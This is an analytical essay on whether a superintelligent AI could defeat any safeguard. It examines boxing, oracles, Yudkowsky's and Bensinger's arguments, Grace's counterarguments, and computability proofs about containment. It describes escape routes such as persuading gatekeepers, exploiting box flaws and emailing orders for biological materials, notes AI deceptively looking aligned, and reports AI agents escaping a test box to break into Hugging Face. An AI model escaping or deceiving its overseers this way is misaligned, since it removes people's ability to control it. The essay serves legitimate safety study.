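# Unstated premises in arguments that a superintelligent AI would defeat any safeguard

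## The claim that no safeguard can hold a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one. Many people who write about the dangers of AI hold that if someone builds one whose aims clash with human interests, no safeguard will hold it. They say it will find a flaw in the computer system that confines it, persuade someone to release it, or do its damage through whatever outputs its makers permit. The claim is older than any AI system now in use and appears in both academic philosophy and popular books.

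The definition is about thinking. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a rough scale, on which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither wording mentions winning. If "superintelligent" meant "able to get whatever it is after", the claim that no safeguard can hold a superintelligence would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about computers, locks or people. A chess engine that can outplay every human alive still cannot win with a bare king against a king and queen. Anyone who claims that great intelligence would beat a particular obstacle has to show it for that obstacle.

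A safeguard is anything people use to stop an AI from doing harm. Some safeguards act on the AI itself, as a speed limiter acts on a lorry's engine. Containment limits what an AI can reach or affect from where it runs. Examples are a computer with no network connection and, outside AI, the sealed cabinet in which a laboratory handles a dangerous virus. Oversight means that people or machines check an AI's actions and can block or reverse them, much as a large company cheque needs a second signature. Other safeguards protect whatever the AI might attack, as a vaccine protects people no matter which laboratory the virus escaped from. Most writing on this subject is about containment, which AI researchers call "boxing". An AI that has left its box still has to get something done outside, so "no safeguard will hold it" does not follow from "no box will hold it", though it is easy to move from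 one claim to the other.

### How the claim developed

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner in a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

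The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful at first. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, reported in dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed that people should go slowly and first create advanced AI inside simulated worlds. The simulation should take in nothing from outside and contain no "red pills", which let people leave a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*. He presented this as the safest route to superintelligence.

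The published paper is more pessimistic. A simulated world is useless unless people watch it, and watching it lets information out into their world. The watchers will also presumably be able to give the AI more access if they choose to. An AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure once it was out. Chalmers argued that a superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Cutting off the conversation does not help if the AI has read human texts, because it can model its watchers from those. So the makers would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, and even then the AI might infer something about them from quirks in the design of its world. Chalmers concluded that the leakproof singularity is an unattainable ideal. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when AI is at human level or somewhat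 above it, because he expected a period in which people could observe such systems, slow them down, or leave them in isolation if they disliked what they saw.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered the narrower case of an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

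The discussion still uses the vocabulary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided methods of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, lists his main methods of capability control: boxing; incentives, which make cooperation benefit the AI; stunting, which limits its abilities or its information; and tripwires, which are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown. Bostrom identified difficulties with several of these. For instance, a boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

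Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then wrote the bluntest version. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI publishes in an edited text, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He gives boxing one sentence, near the end of an entry on human psychology, saying that it "can only work on relatively weak AGIs" because the human operators "are not secure systems". In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the larger case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then they found the old debate about boxes rather quaint. They point out in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, that AI companies make every effort to connect their systems to the internet.

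### Four strengths of the claim

These arguments assume that the AI wants to get out, in the sense that it selects actions that lead to its release, whether or not it has feelings. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody in a position to interfere. There is a large dispute about that, but it is separate from the question of whether a safeguard would hold, so the discussion below assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI wants out.

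Given that, let *c* be the probability that the safeguards fail. Writers who seem to agree with one another turn out to hold quite different views about *c*:

1. Escape is logically certain. No possible arrangement of safeguards could hold a superintelligence, just as no possible search could turn up a largest prime number. Here *c* is 1, and someone can prove it.
2. Escape is certain in practice. Some arrangement might work in principle, but nobody is going to have it in place in time, and *c* is so close to 1 that anyone making plans should treat it as 1.
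3. Escape is likely. *c* is above one half, and the safeguards have a real chance.
4. Escape cannot be ruled out. *c* is above zero, and nobody can show that the safeguards will hold.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that, as a matter of logic, no safeguard can hold a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who might be expected to support the claim, supply one. They write that you could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them, which they call safe but useless. Their real argument is about the uselessness and needs separate treatment, but their example shows that the claim can at most cover safeguards that leave the AI able to do the work its makers wanted from it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), whose title states the claim flatly, comes nearest to logical certainty. It draws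 on computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out. But a theorem about what no program can work out in general does not prove that a particular AI would escape a particular box.

Chalmers belongs under "certain in practice", although one of his statements sounds like a claim of logical impossibility. He writes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless", but he is referring to information reaching the observers, who get some just by observing. He qualifies his claim about the AI itself getting out, writing that confining a superintelligence is "almost certainly impossible". He drops the qualifier for a superintelligence that can communicate with people, and for one that cannot communicate but that people watch and that knows something of their world, for example from human texts.

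Yudkowsky also stops short of claiming that no safeguard could ever work. Before the list starts, he writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence (one with the aims its makers intended) in six months. He compares the situation to the history of neural networks, in which researchers spent decades using a fragile component, the sigmoid function, before they settled on a very simple one that worked much better. He denies that anyone will find the equivalent simple ideas in time and apply them correctly on "the first critical try", meaning the first time that a mistake would kill everyone.

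The disclaimer is mostly about giving AI good aims, but it applies to the whole list, including the entry on boxing. Describing a box that could work given a century of engineering therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who has already conceded that kind of point, and it would be a mistake to cite him for the view that containment is impossible under any conditions. His claims also vary in strength more than his tone suggests. He writes that a sufficiently powerful system with a decent channel to the world "will not find it difficult" to become overpowering, and that being able to show outputs to humans is "probably sufficient" for a much smarter AI to get free. He also allows that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at logical tic-tac-toe.

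The 2025 book is harder to place, because its headline is about death and only indirectly about escape. The title also leaves out a condition. *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the authors mean everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques. That is again a claim of certainty in practice. (The reviewer agrees with the thesis after adding "probably" before "dies", which moves him down to "likely".) AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the message as a prediction that people will lose control by default, that is, unless somebody changes something. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says only that a smart enough AI "likely could" talk a suspicious gatekeeper into opening the box. A footnote there describes how Yudkowsky, playing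 the AI in a private chat, once won a twenty-dollar bet by persuading his opponent to let him out. One human persuading another is decent evidence that gatekeepers are fallible, but it doesn't provide a figure for *c*.

Bostrom's statements fall at more than one point on the scale. In an account of the book's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains that controls must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it "may be impossible" to constrain it, which matches "cannot be ruled out" on the scale. A year after the book, Bostrom was much firmer, saying that we cannot expect to keep the genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time" (quoted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us*, 2015). The paper on oracles, which uses the phrase "potentially dangerous", stays at the cautious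 end. So does Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), which grants that confinement is a low-quality solution but argues that it can stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure.

Bostrom's "even for a short time" raises the question of how long the safeguards have to last, which most versions of the claim leave open. If a box had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given month, for example, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of failing within a year and about a 70 per cent chance within ten years. Whether it would probably hold therefore depends on how long it is needed. Chalmers's "initial period" and Bostrom's "forever" are thus not in direct conflict, although "even for a short time" does conflict with any hope of containing a true superintelligence for a useful interval.

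In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skill got out of their box and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If systems well short of superintelligence can get out of the boxes that companies now build, a superintelligence presumably could too. This is fair support for "likely", and for "certain in practice" if boxes stay as they are. It doesn't show whether a much better box would hold.

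### What depends on the answer

If capability control cannot work against a superintelligence, then safety has to come from motivation selection, which EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines as influencing what the AI wants to do. The chance that a hostile superintelligence gets loose is the chance that its aims are bad multiplied by *c*. Suppose there is one chance in five that the aims are bad (another invented number). Safeguards that fail half the time reduce the danger from 20 per cent to 10. Safeguards that fail 99 times in 100 reduce it only to 19.8, and may not be worth paying for. So whether failure is "likely" or "certain in practice" determines whether the field should split its effort or put nearly all of it into the AI's aims. Yudkowsky and Soares take the second view. They allow that good aims could work in principle, but not that people could keep a hostile AI in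 a box and use it for good ends.

A second consequence is that Yudkowsky's case that good aims are out of reach depends partly on his case that containment fails. Much of his pessimism about aims comes from the premise that people get only one try. He thinks that with unlimited retries they would solve the problem in a hundred years or so. A safeguard that held for a while would provide retries, because the makers could find out that an AI's aims were bad and still be alive to fix them. Yudkowsky answers that people can experiment safely only on weak systems, and that many of the worst problems will first appear in strong ones. How good that answer is depends on how capable a system must be before safeguards fail. Chalmers expected them to do some good for AI at human level and a little above, and almost none for a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. The classic texts do not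 cover most of the very wide range of machines between those two levels.

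## Finding and stating the missing premises

A missing premise is an unstated claim that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow. Someone who says "the chemist's won't be open, it's Sunday" is assuming that this chemist's doesn't open on Sundays, and the conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption. The argument that no safeguard will hold a superintelligence has several missing premises, and they are harder to spot than this one.

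An argument that a superintelligent AI would defeat any safeguard isn't bad just because it has unstated premises, since nearly all arguments outside logic textbooks have them. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, the philosopher David Hitchcock reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated reasons in 6 per cent of a sample of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7 per cent of a sample from callers to radio phone-in programmes.

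### What the argument needs and what its author believes

In a 1982 paper, the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished two kinds of implicit assumption that people often confuse, as Burke (1985) explains in *Unstated Premises*. "Used" assumptions are the ones an arguer actually relied on, consciously or not, while "needed" assumptions are the ones that would make the argument a good one. You can work out what Yudkowsky's argument needs from the text, but you would have to study Yudkowsky himself to find out which assumptions he used. He may well believe that a superintelligence could do almost anything, but his argument may need a much weaker assumption.

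Ennis's rule for needed assumptions is to be generous: if a plausible claim and an implausible one would both close the gap, it isn't fair to tell the arguer that he needs the implausible one. In practice this favours the weaker claim. A claim is weaker than another if it follows from the other but not vice versa. For example, "every safeguard that anyone will build in the next twenty years has a flaw" is weaker than "every safeguard that anyone could ever build has a flaw". The weaker claim can never be less probable, because it is true whenever the stronger one is.

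The argument that a superintelligent AI would defeat any safeguard doesn't require the AI to foresee everything, so a critic who correctly points out that no machine can do this hasn't refuted it. For example, an AI trying to get past one tired operator on a night shift doesn't need to predict unrelated events such as next month's weather.

If you keep weakening the premise, though, you end up with "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion", which Burke noticed is always the weakest claim that closes the gap. Here that is something like "if an AI is superintelligent, no safeguard will hold it". Burke considers adding this claim always harmless but never useful. Nobody can object to it, since the argument fails without it, but it only repeats the leap that we wanted to examine.

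Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, instead proposed generalising that bare "if … then" sentence as far as you plausibly can. One of his examples is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. On his account, the arguer is committed to something like "any substance no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal". You can test that premise by looking for a parallel argument with true premises and a false conclusion. Hitchcock notes that, by the same reasoning, someone in the nineteenth century would have had to legalise heroin, since it was no more dangerous than opium.

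Burke thinks that a counterexample to a broad generalisation should only make us replace it with a narrower one, if that is enough for the argument. A workable compromise is to split the inference into steps, state each step as weakly as the conclusion allows, and then look for counterexamples to each. Burke would not call every such step a premise in the strict sense, since some are just things that must be true for the inference to be good. But an argument with a false step of that kind is flawed, whatever we call the step.

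Hitchcock denies that arguments of this kind have a missing premise. He observes that people who reason this way don't feel they have left anything out, even when they are only talking to themselves. He prefers to say that the inference relies on a general rule, and to ask whether that rule holds.

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Wulfsohn (2018) recalls being convinced that a superintelligent machine would arrive suddenly and hold complete power over humanity. This "god scenario" dominated his thinking, even though he would have put its probability well under 50 per cent if asked. Other outcomes, such as AI improving slowly from human level or humans keeping direct control of their invention, "felt much less real", and he didn't think about them much. He remembers being surprised that he couldn't rule out any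 of the scenario's key components. But being unable to rule out each of several steps is a poor reason to expect all of them, and he seems to have known this whenever he stopped to calculate. His thinking changed when research made him consider other scenarios concretely. He still regards the god scenario as a real possibility, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the same pull led others in the field to make worse decisions. His essay describes only his own experience, but it makes it easier to believe that intelligent people could hold a conclusion for years without listing its premises.

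### Six premises behind one sentence

Item 2 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in MIRI's edition, is the best text to work on because it is short and much of the argument depends on it. Yudkowsky claims that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" will easily work its way up to overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. A channel is any route by which an AI's output can affect the world, including a person who reads it. Bandwidth is how much information the channel carries in a given time. Yudkowsky gives no figure for "medium", though his example uses the internet and email.

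The sentence doesn't mention safeguards. To reach the conclusion that they will fail, we need something like this:

- There is a level of cognitive power at which any AI with a medium-bandwidth channel can easily become overpowering. (This is what item 2 asserts.)
- An AI that does useful work behind safeguards still has such a channel.
- Somebody will run an AI at that level, behind safeguards.
- That AI will want out. (Granted here for the sake of argument.)
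- Therefore the safeguards will fail.

Yudkowsky supports item 2 by describing one route, in which the AI gets onto the internet, orders biological materials by email, and bribes or persuades an unwitting person to mix them into the beginnings of a nanotechnology factory. He calls this a lower bound. If one route is physically open, a clever enough mind can take it, and a cleverer mind may find a better one.

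Suppose the chemistry works. The example still starts with the AI getting access to the internet, and for an AI in a box that is the whole escape. So there must have been a flaw in the box, and the AI must have found it. After that it has to know what its messages will do, for instance that the supplier will fill the order and that the person with the beaker won't ask questions. It needs money and some weeks of deliveries. Nobody must intervene in those weeks. And all this must be true of a machine that somebody really builds. Written out, the requirements are these:

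1. Every safeguard that people would build has a flaw, meaning some course of action open to the AI that leads past it.
2. The AI can find such a flaw from the information it has.
3. It foresees the effects of its actions well enough to use the flaw.
4. It has the time, the materials and the channel that the plan requires.
5. The defenders do not stop it, because they fail to notice or because they respond too late or too feebly.
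6. The system that people really build reaches this level of ability while it is still behind those safeguards.

A gatekeeper who would give in to the right message counts as a flaw under premise 1, so the list covers persuasion as well as hacking. For each premise, it is easy to imagine a case where only that premise is false and the box holds. For example, the flaw might be in a chip whose design the AI has never seen and can't work out, or the AI might find the flaw but set off an alarm while escaping through it. An AI could also escape by luck, without foreseeing anything, but nobody bases the claim on that possibility.

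The first five premises determine *c*, the probability that the safeguards fail against a superintelligence that wants to get out. Premise 6 concerns whether such a superintelligence will exist. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the first five premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. Then *c* is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which is enough for "likely" but far short of "certain in practice". For *c* to reach 99 per cent, each premise would have to be about 99.8 per cent probable.

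Multiplying probabilities this way is easy to abuse, because it can make almost anything look improbable. Supporters of the claim will say that the AI has many routes and needs only one to work. If there were ten unrelated routes, each with a one-in-four chance, at least one would work about 94 per cent of the time. This assumes the AI gets to try all ten, which depends on what the people running the safeguards do after the first failure. The probabilities given to the premises therefore have to reflect the chance that any route succeeds.

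### Two earlier attempts to write the premises down

Chalmers asked where he could find the argument for AI catastrophe laid out with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He called the structure artificial because he thinks people hold the view as a probabilistic judgement from many lines of evidence, not as the result of a deduction. That is a fair warning, but a probabilistic judgement about escape still depends on how probable the steps are.

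His argument is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as humans do. He argues that such systems, by default, will not value human survival and will want to kill everyone if they can, and that early ones will be capable of doing so. From these premises he concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone unless a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination comes first, and he thinks none will come in time.

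Of the six premises on our list, Bensinger states the sixth explicitly, as a separate claim that early systems will reach the dangerous level. Containment does not appear among his premises. The first five are implicit in his phrase about being capable enough to kill everyone. He explains that phrase in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough to take control whatever others do, and an AI in that position has already got past its safeguards. He acknowledges that the claim would fail if there were no way to use intelligence to take over the world, or if early systems weren't clever enough to find one. He also admits that MIRI has never written up, in one canonical place, its reasons for expecting these systems to be very powerful.

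Bensinger's premise linking the others to the conclusion is an example of Burke's harmless and useless sentence. Bensinger regards it as fairly obvious, but he considers the objection that several "strong defaults" might not jointly be strong enough to make ruin very likely. One of his replies is to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make the linking premise true. This closes the gap, but the whole question is then whether the defaults are strong in that sense. His other reply, to switch to explicit probabilities, is better.

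Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, works from the opposite side. Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, outlines the standard case and lists the gaps she sees, adding that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable". Many are about whether AI would have goals at all, or bad ones. Those that bear on safeguards sit mostly in her section on whether superhuman AI could overpower humanity:

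- For an AI to be vastly better than people at a task, the task must leave room for improvement, and some tasks don't. Nobody can beat the best humans at tic-tac-toe. This affects premises 2 and 3.
- Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy also bring power, and an AI may have few of them. This affects premise 4.
- The AI will face people who have the latest AI tools, so "human level" is a moving target. This affects premise 5.
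- Feedback loops, in which AI improves AI, can run at very different speeds, and a slow one gives people years to adapt. This affects premise 6.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is far below superintelligence. Her objections lose some force as the gap between AI and humans widens. The objection about tools is weaker if the tools don't keep up with the AI, and the one about money is weaker if a much cleverer AI can earn or steal it. A wider gap doesn't affect her point about tic-tac-toe.

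Her most effective move is the kind of test that Hitchcock recommends. She replaces "superhuman AI system" with "corporation" throughout the standard argument. Corporations pursue goals that don't match human values very well, and a large corporation can do things far beyond any individual. The parallel argument concludes that corporations will destroy the world or take it over, and few people believe that. You can answer that corporations consist of people, who rein them in, or that corporations aren't clever or coherent enough, but Grace points out that the original argument then has to mention those differences. The first is probably the most relevant to safeguards. A corporation that planned something monstrous would need thousands of employees to keep quiet, whereas an AI might need none, and premise 5 is largely about that difference.

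Grace ends up thinking that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### One capability for every safeguard

Even with the premises listed, people can combine them incorrectly. One old mistake is to swap the order of "every" and "some". Every lock has some key that opens it, but it does not follow that some key opens every lock.

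Write D(*k*, *s*) for "an AI at capability level *k* defeats safeguard *s*". Then compare these two claims:

- ∀*s* ∃*k* D(*k*, *s*): for every safeguard there is some level of capability that defeats it.
- ∃*k* ∀*s* D(*k*, *s*): there is some level of capability that defeats every safeguard.

The second claim, that a single AI could beat every safeguard, is much stronger. Suppose there is an endless series of better and better safeguards, and that beating the *n*th takes an AI of at least level *n*. Then every safeguard is beatable by some AI, but no single AI can beat them all.

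Informal arguments about boxing easily slide between the claim that for every box there is some AI that could escape it and the stronger claim that a single AI could escape every box. Somebody proposes a box, and somebody else describes an AI clever enough to get out of it. The first person improves the box, the second improves the AI, and after several rounds everyone feels that the AI has won. But each round supports only the weaker claim, and each involves a different AI. One was a brilliant hacker and another a brilliant psychologist, but nobody has described a single system that could escape all the boxes.

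Yudkowsky doesn't seem to make this mistake in item 2. He puts "sufficiently high" before "any medium-bandwidth channel", so the natural reading is that he asserts the stronger claim outright. He therefore needs to argue for it, and one worked example of a route is not enough.

The first of two good repairs uses the fact that people will build only a limited number of safeguards before the question is settled. If there are fifty designs, and each can be beaten by an AI at some level of capability, then an AI at the highest of those levels beats them all, provided that a more capable AI can always do whatever a less capable one can. With that proviso and a finite number of safeguards, the inference is valid. The proviso fails if one system can be better at hacking and another at reading people, and today's AI systems are uneven in that way. It is easier to accept for a superintelligence, which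 by definition far exceeds people in virtually every domain. A more serious worry is that the makers may use each generation of AI to improve the safeguards for the next, so that the level needed to beat them all would keep rising.

The other repair is to find a weakness that every useful safeguard shares. Yudkowsky thinks this weakness is people, because a much smarter AI probably only needs to show them its outputs to defeat a safeguard. In item 10 of *AGI Ruin* he adds that this holds especially for an AI trained on terabytes of internet text. If he is right, the ability to steer people is enough to defeat every safeguard that has people in it. This is a real reason for the stronger claim, but it depends almost entirely on premise 3, since the AI has to know how its words will affect the people who read them.

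Neither repair shows that a particular AI has the capability in question. That requires premise 6, which has less support than you might expect. Bensinger argues that gaining a decisive advantage is very likely limited by the quality of thinking rather than by anything else, and that abilities come in jumps. An AI that gets 90 per cent of the way through designing a nanomachine does not get 90 per cent of the effect. This second point also helps the defenders, because an AI that gets 90 per cent of the way through an escape is still contained and may well have left evidence of what it was doing.

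### Superintelligence defined as success

People can also make the claim true by accident, by letting "superintelligent" come to mean "able to get out". The claim is then empty, for the reason already given about definitions that build in winning. Few people would propose such a definition openly. What happens more often is that the word changes meaning halfway through:

- People will soon build superintelligence. (Here the word means much better thinking, and the evidence is progress in AI.)
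- No safeguard can hold a superintelligence. (Here it means something that defeats whatever is in its way.)
- So people will soon build something that no safeguard can hold.

Each premise may be true in its own sense of the word, but the conclusion needs one sense throughout.

In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains what he means by a "dangerous" level of intelligence by listing feats. One example is a system smart enough to get unauthorised access to the internet and then build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. Another is a system that has any two-way channel to humans and is smart enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery". By this definition, a box won't hold a system at the dangerous level. Yudkowsky uses the definition to mark the point after which a mistake is fatal, and listing feats is a sensible way to do that. A reader would be wrong only to take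 the definition as evidence that very intelligent systems will be able to perform the feats.

To repair the argument, one can define the AI by how well it thinks, then argue separately that thinking that well would let it escape containment. Bensinger supplies the definition. His STEM-level threshold is about reasoning in the sciences, and he suggests a more measurable version, matching smart human performance across all the work in one hard science. Yudkowsky also separates intelligence from capability, at least in his notation. In item 10 he writes of a dangerous level of "intelligence*capability". If this is literally a product, containment could keep it below that level by limiting capability enough. But he adds in the same passage that anything substantially smarter than you is a threat at "any realistic level of capability".

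That answer is an empirical claim, and Grace has evidence against it. She reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls well short of world domination. Elephants are also cleverer than gnats and do not rule them, but this example is weak because elephants have never tried. The figures about people are better evidence, but they cover a narrow range of ability. Grace anticipates this reply and argues that the human range isn't that narrow. In chess, she says, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which is comparable with rough guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. Still, on Chalmers's scale we would be the mice, and mice do badly against people who have decided to get rid of them, although very large numbers of mice survive. Human society provides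 evidence against the idea that a slightly superhuman AI would defeat any safeguard, but much less evidence about a mind at the top of Chalmers's scale.

### How much is "sufficiently"?

The phrase "sufficiently high cognitive powers" is a sufficiency clause. It doesn't specify how much capability the writer means, which makes the claim very hard to refute. If an AI tries to escape and fails, a defender of the claim can say that it wasn't sufficiently capable, and can give the same reply after every later failure.

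A claim with this structure can still be true and well supported. A sufficiently strong earthquake would bring down any building in Tokyo, and counting the buildings left standing after past earthquakes wouldn't refute that. We believe it because we understand forces and materials. The claim becomes useful once an engineer states a magnitude. People may plan around a claim with a sufficiency clause as if it already included one.

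There is also an inconsistency to watch for in how people handle evidence. Let H be the claim that a superintelligence would get past its safeguards, and let E be the event that some present-day AI gets out of its box during a test. By the rules of probability,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

So P(H) is a weighted average of what you would believe after an escape and what you would believe after no escape. If you are 70 per cent confident in H, think an escape as likely as not, and would go up to 75 per cent on seeing one, then you must go down to 65 per cent if the AI stays in. If you would remain at exactly 70 per cent after seeing it stay in, you must also remain there after seeing it escape. Anyone who took the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as support for the claim must therefore count an AI staying contained as evidence against it, even if only weak evidence.

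Defenders can repair the clause by naming a level, and some have partly done so. The feats in item 3 are useful here, because people could test for some of the abilities they require without releasing a system, for example by measuring how well it finds flaws in software or predicts what a particular person will do. Bensinger also gives a time frame. He dates the "invention" of STEM-level AGI from the moment a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working one within a year, and he thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of that moment, and plausibly within three months or a year. If people are still around after five years, that will count heavily against him, but nobody would be left to confirm the prediction if he were right.

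Yudkowsky instead answers that weak systems are the wrong place to look. In items 12 to 14 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that running at a high level of intelligence is a drastic change of conditions, which opens up options that a weaker system never had. He supposes that deliberately looking aligned to deceive the programmers comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems first appear. If so, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear only after that one does. This is by his own account a rough guess, and it concerns an AI's aims more than the safeguards that contain it. But if the reasoning carries over to safeguards, it gives a substantive reason why a hundred failed escapes by weak systems might be little evidence about a strong one. The same reasoning applies to successful escapes, so anyone who uses it to dismiss the failed ones can't then put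 much weight on those that succeeded.

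## The proof that containment cannot be computed

Most arguments that no safeguard can contain a superintelligence are informal. The best-known exception is a theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues, who argue from computability theory that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". The theorem is correct, but people often draw a much stronger conclusion from it. Haider, for instance, writes that the halting problem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and similar results "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". That conclusion requires several premises that the theorem does not supply.

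### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is the task of determining, correctly and in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input.

Running a program and waiting won't always show whether it halts, because a program still running after a year might halt the next day. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted since 1742, is that no such number exists. Anyone who could tell whether the program halts could therefore settle the conjecture.

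Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose somebody had written one, called `halts`. Then somebody else could write this:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If `halts` reports that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` loops forever, and if it reports that `contrary` will loop, `contrary` stops. Either way the report is wrong, so no program can always be right about halting.

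In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond halting. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can tell in every case whether a given program has such a property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the commercial example of whether an AI agent "stays within its refund limit".

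To see how the proof works, suppose you had a detector that could always recognise programs that test whether a number is prime. To find out whether some program *x* halts on input *w*, write a new program that first runs *x* on *w*, discards the result, and then tests whether its own input is prime. The new program is a prime tester if *x* halts on *w*; otherwise it never reaches the test. Your detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof along the same lines.

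Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the program is more than a hundred lines long. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) describes the distinction as one between what a machine does and how it does it.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two jobs. One is to work out whether running a program on a given input will harm humans. The other is to disable the program if it will, and to let it run if it won't. They prove that no program can always do the first job, using a construction that amounts to this:

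```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    harm_humans()
```

Here `T` is any program, and `harm_humans` is some action that harms people and takes a finite time. `T` runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone, and `halt_harm` therefore harms people exactly when `T` halts. A checker that could always predict harm could solve the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

The proof assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program that any computer can run, and that its input, the state of the world, may include any such program. Predicting whether the machine will do harm is then as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will.

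Intelligence plays no part in the proof, and `halt_harm` is a stupid program. The theorem applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that launching an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and that we use our phones every day regardless. They doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence, and they may be right. But if the theorem alone showed that nobody can contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody can contain a weather app. The popular conclusion needs at least these further premises:

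1. The checker has to be right about every possible program.
2. The AI may run any program whatever.
3. Blocking a program because you can't tell whether it is safe counts as a failure.
4. Programs have unlimited time and memory.

### Right about every program

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but a checker can still be right about a particular program. For any one program and input, either the checker that always prints "harmful" or the one that always prints "safe" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which.

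The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this its main objection a few weeks after the theorem appeared. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

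In formal verification, engineers state mathematically what a particular program must do, then prove that it does it, with a computer checking each step. They have done this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and for CompCert, a compiler. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) also points to verified software, and sets conditions that a proof must meet before it guarantees that a system in use is safe. For example, the program that checks the proof must never accept a bad one, and the mathematical definitions must capture what people mean by safety. Some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given system of axioms.

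Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" as an illustration. A busy beaver is, roughly, the program of a given tiny size that writes the most symbols before halting, and no general procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size. Case-by-case work can still settle particular sizes. Their 2021 paper reported about 40 unresolved programs of size five, and in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that size completely with a computer-checked proof. Size six is still unsolved.

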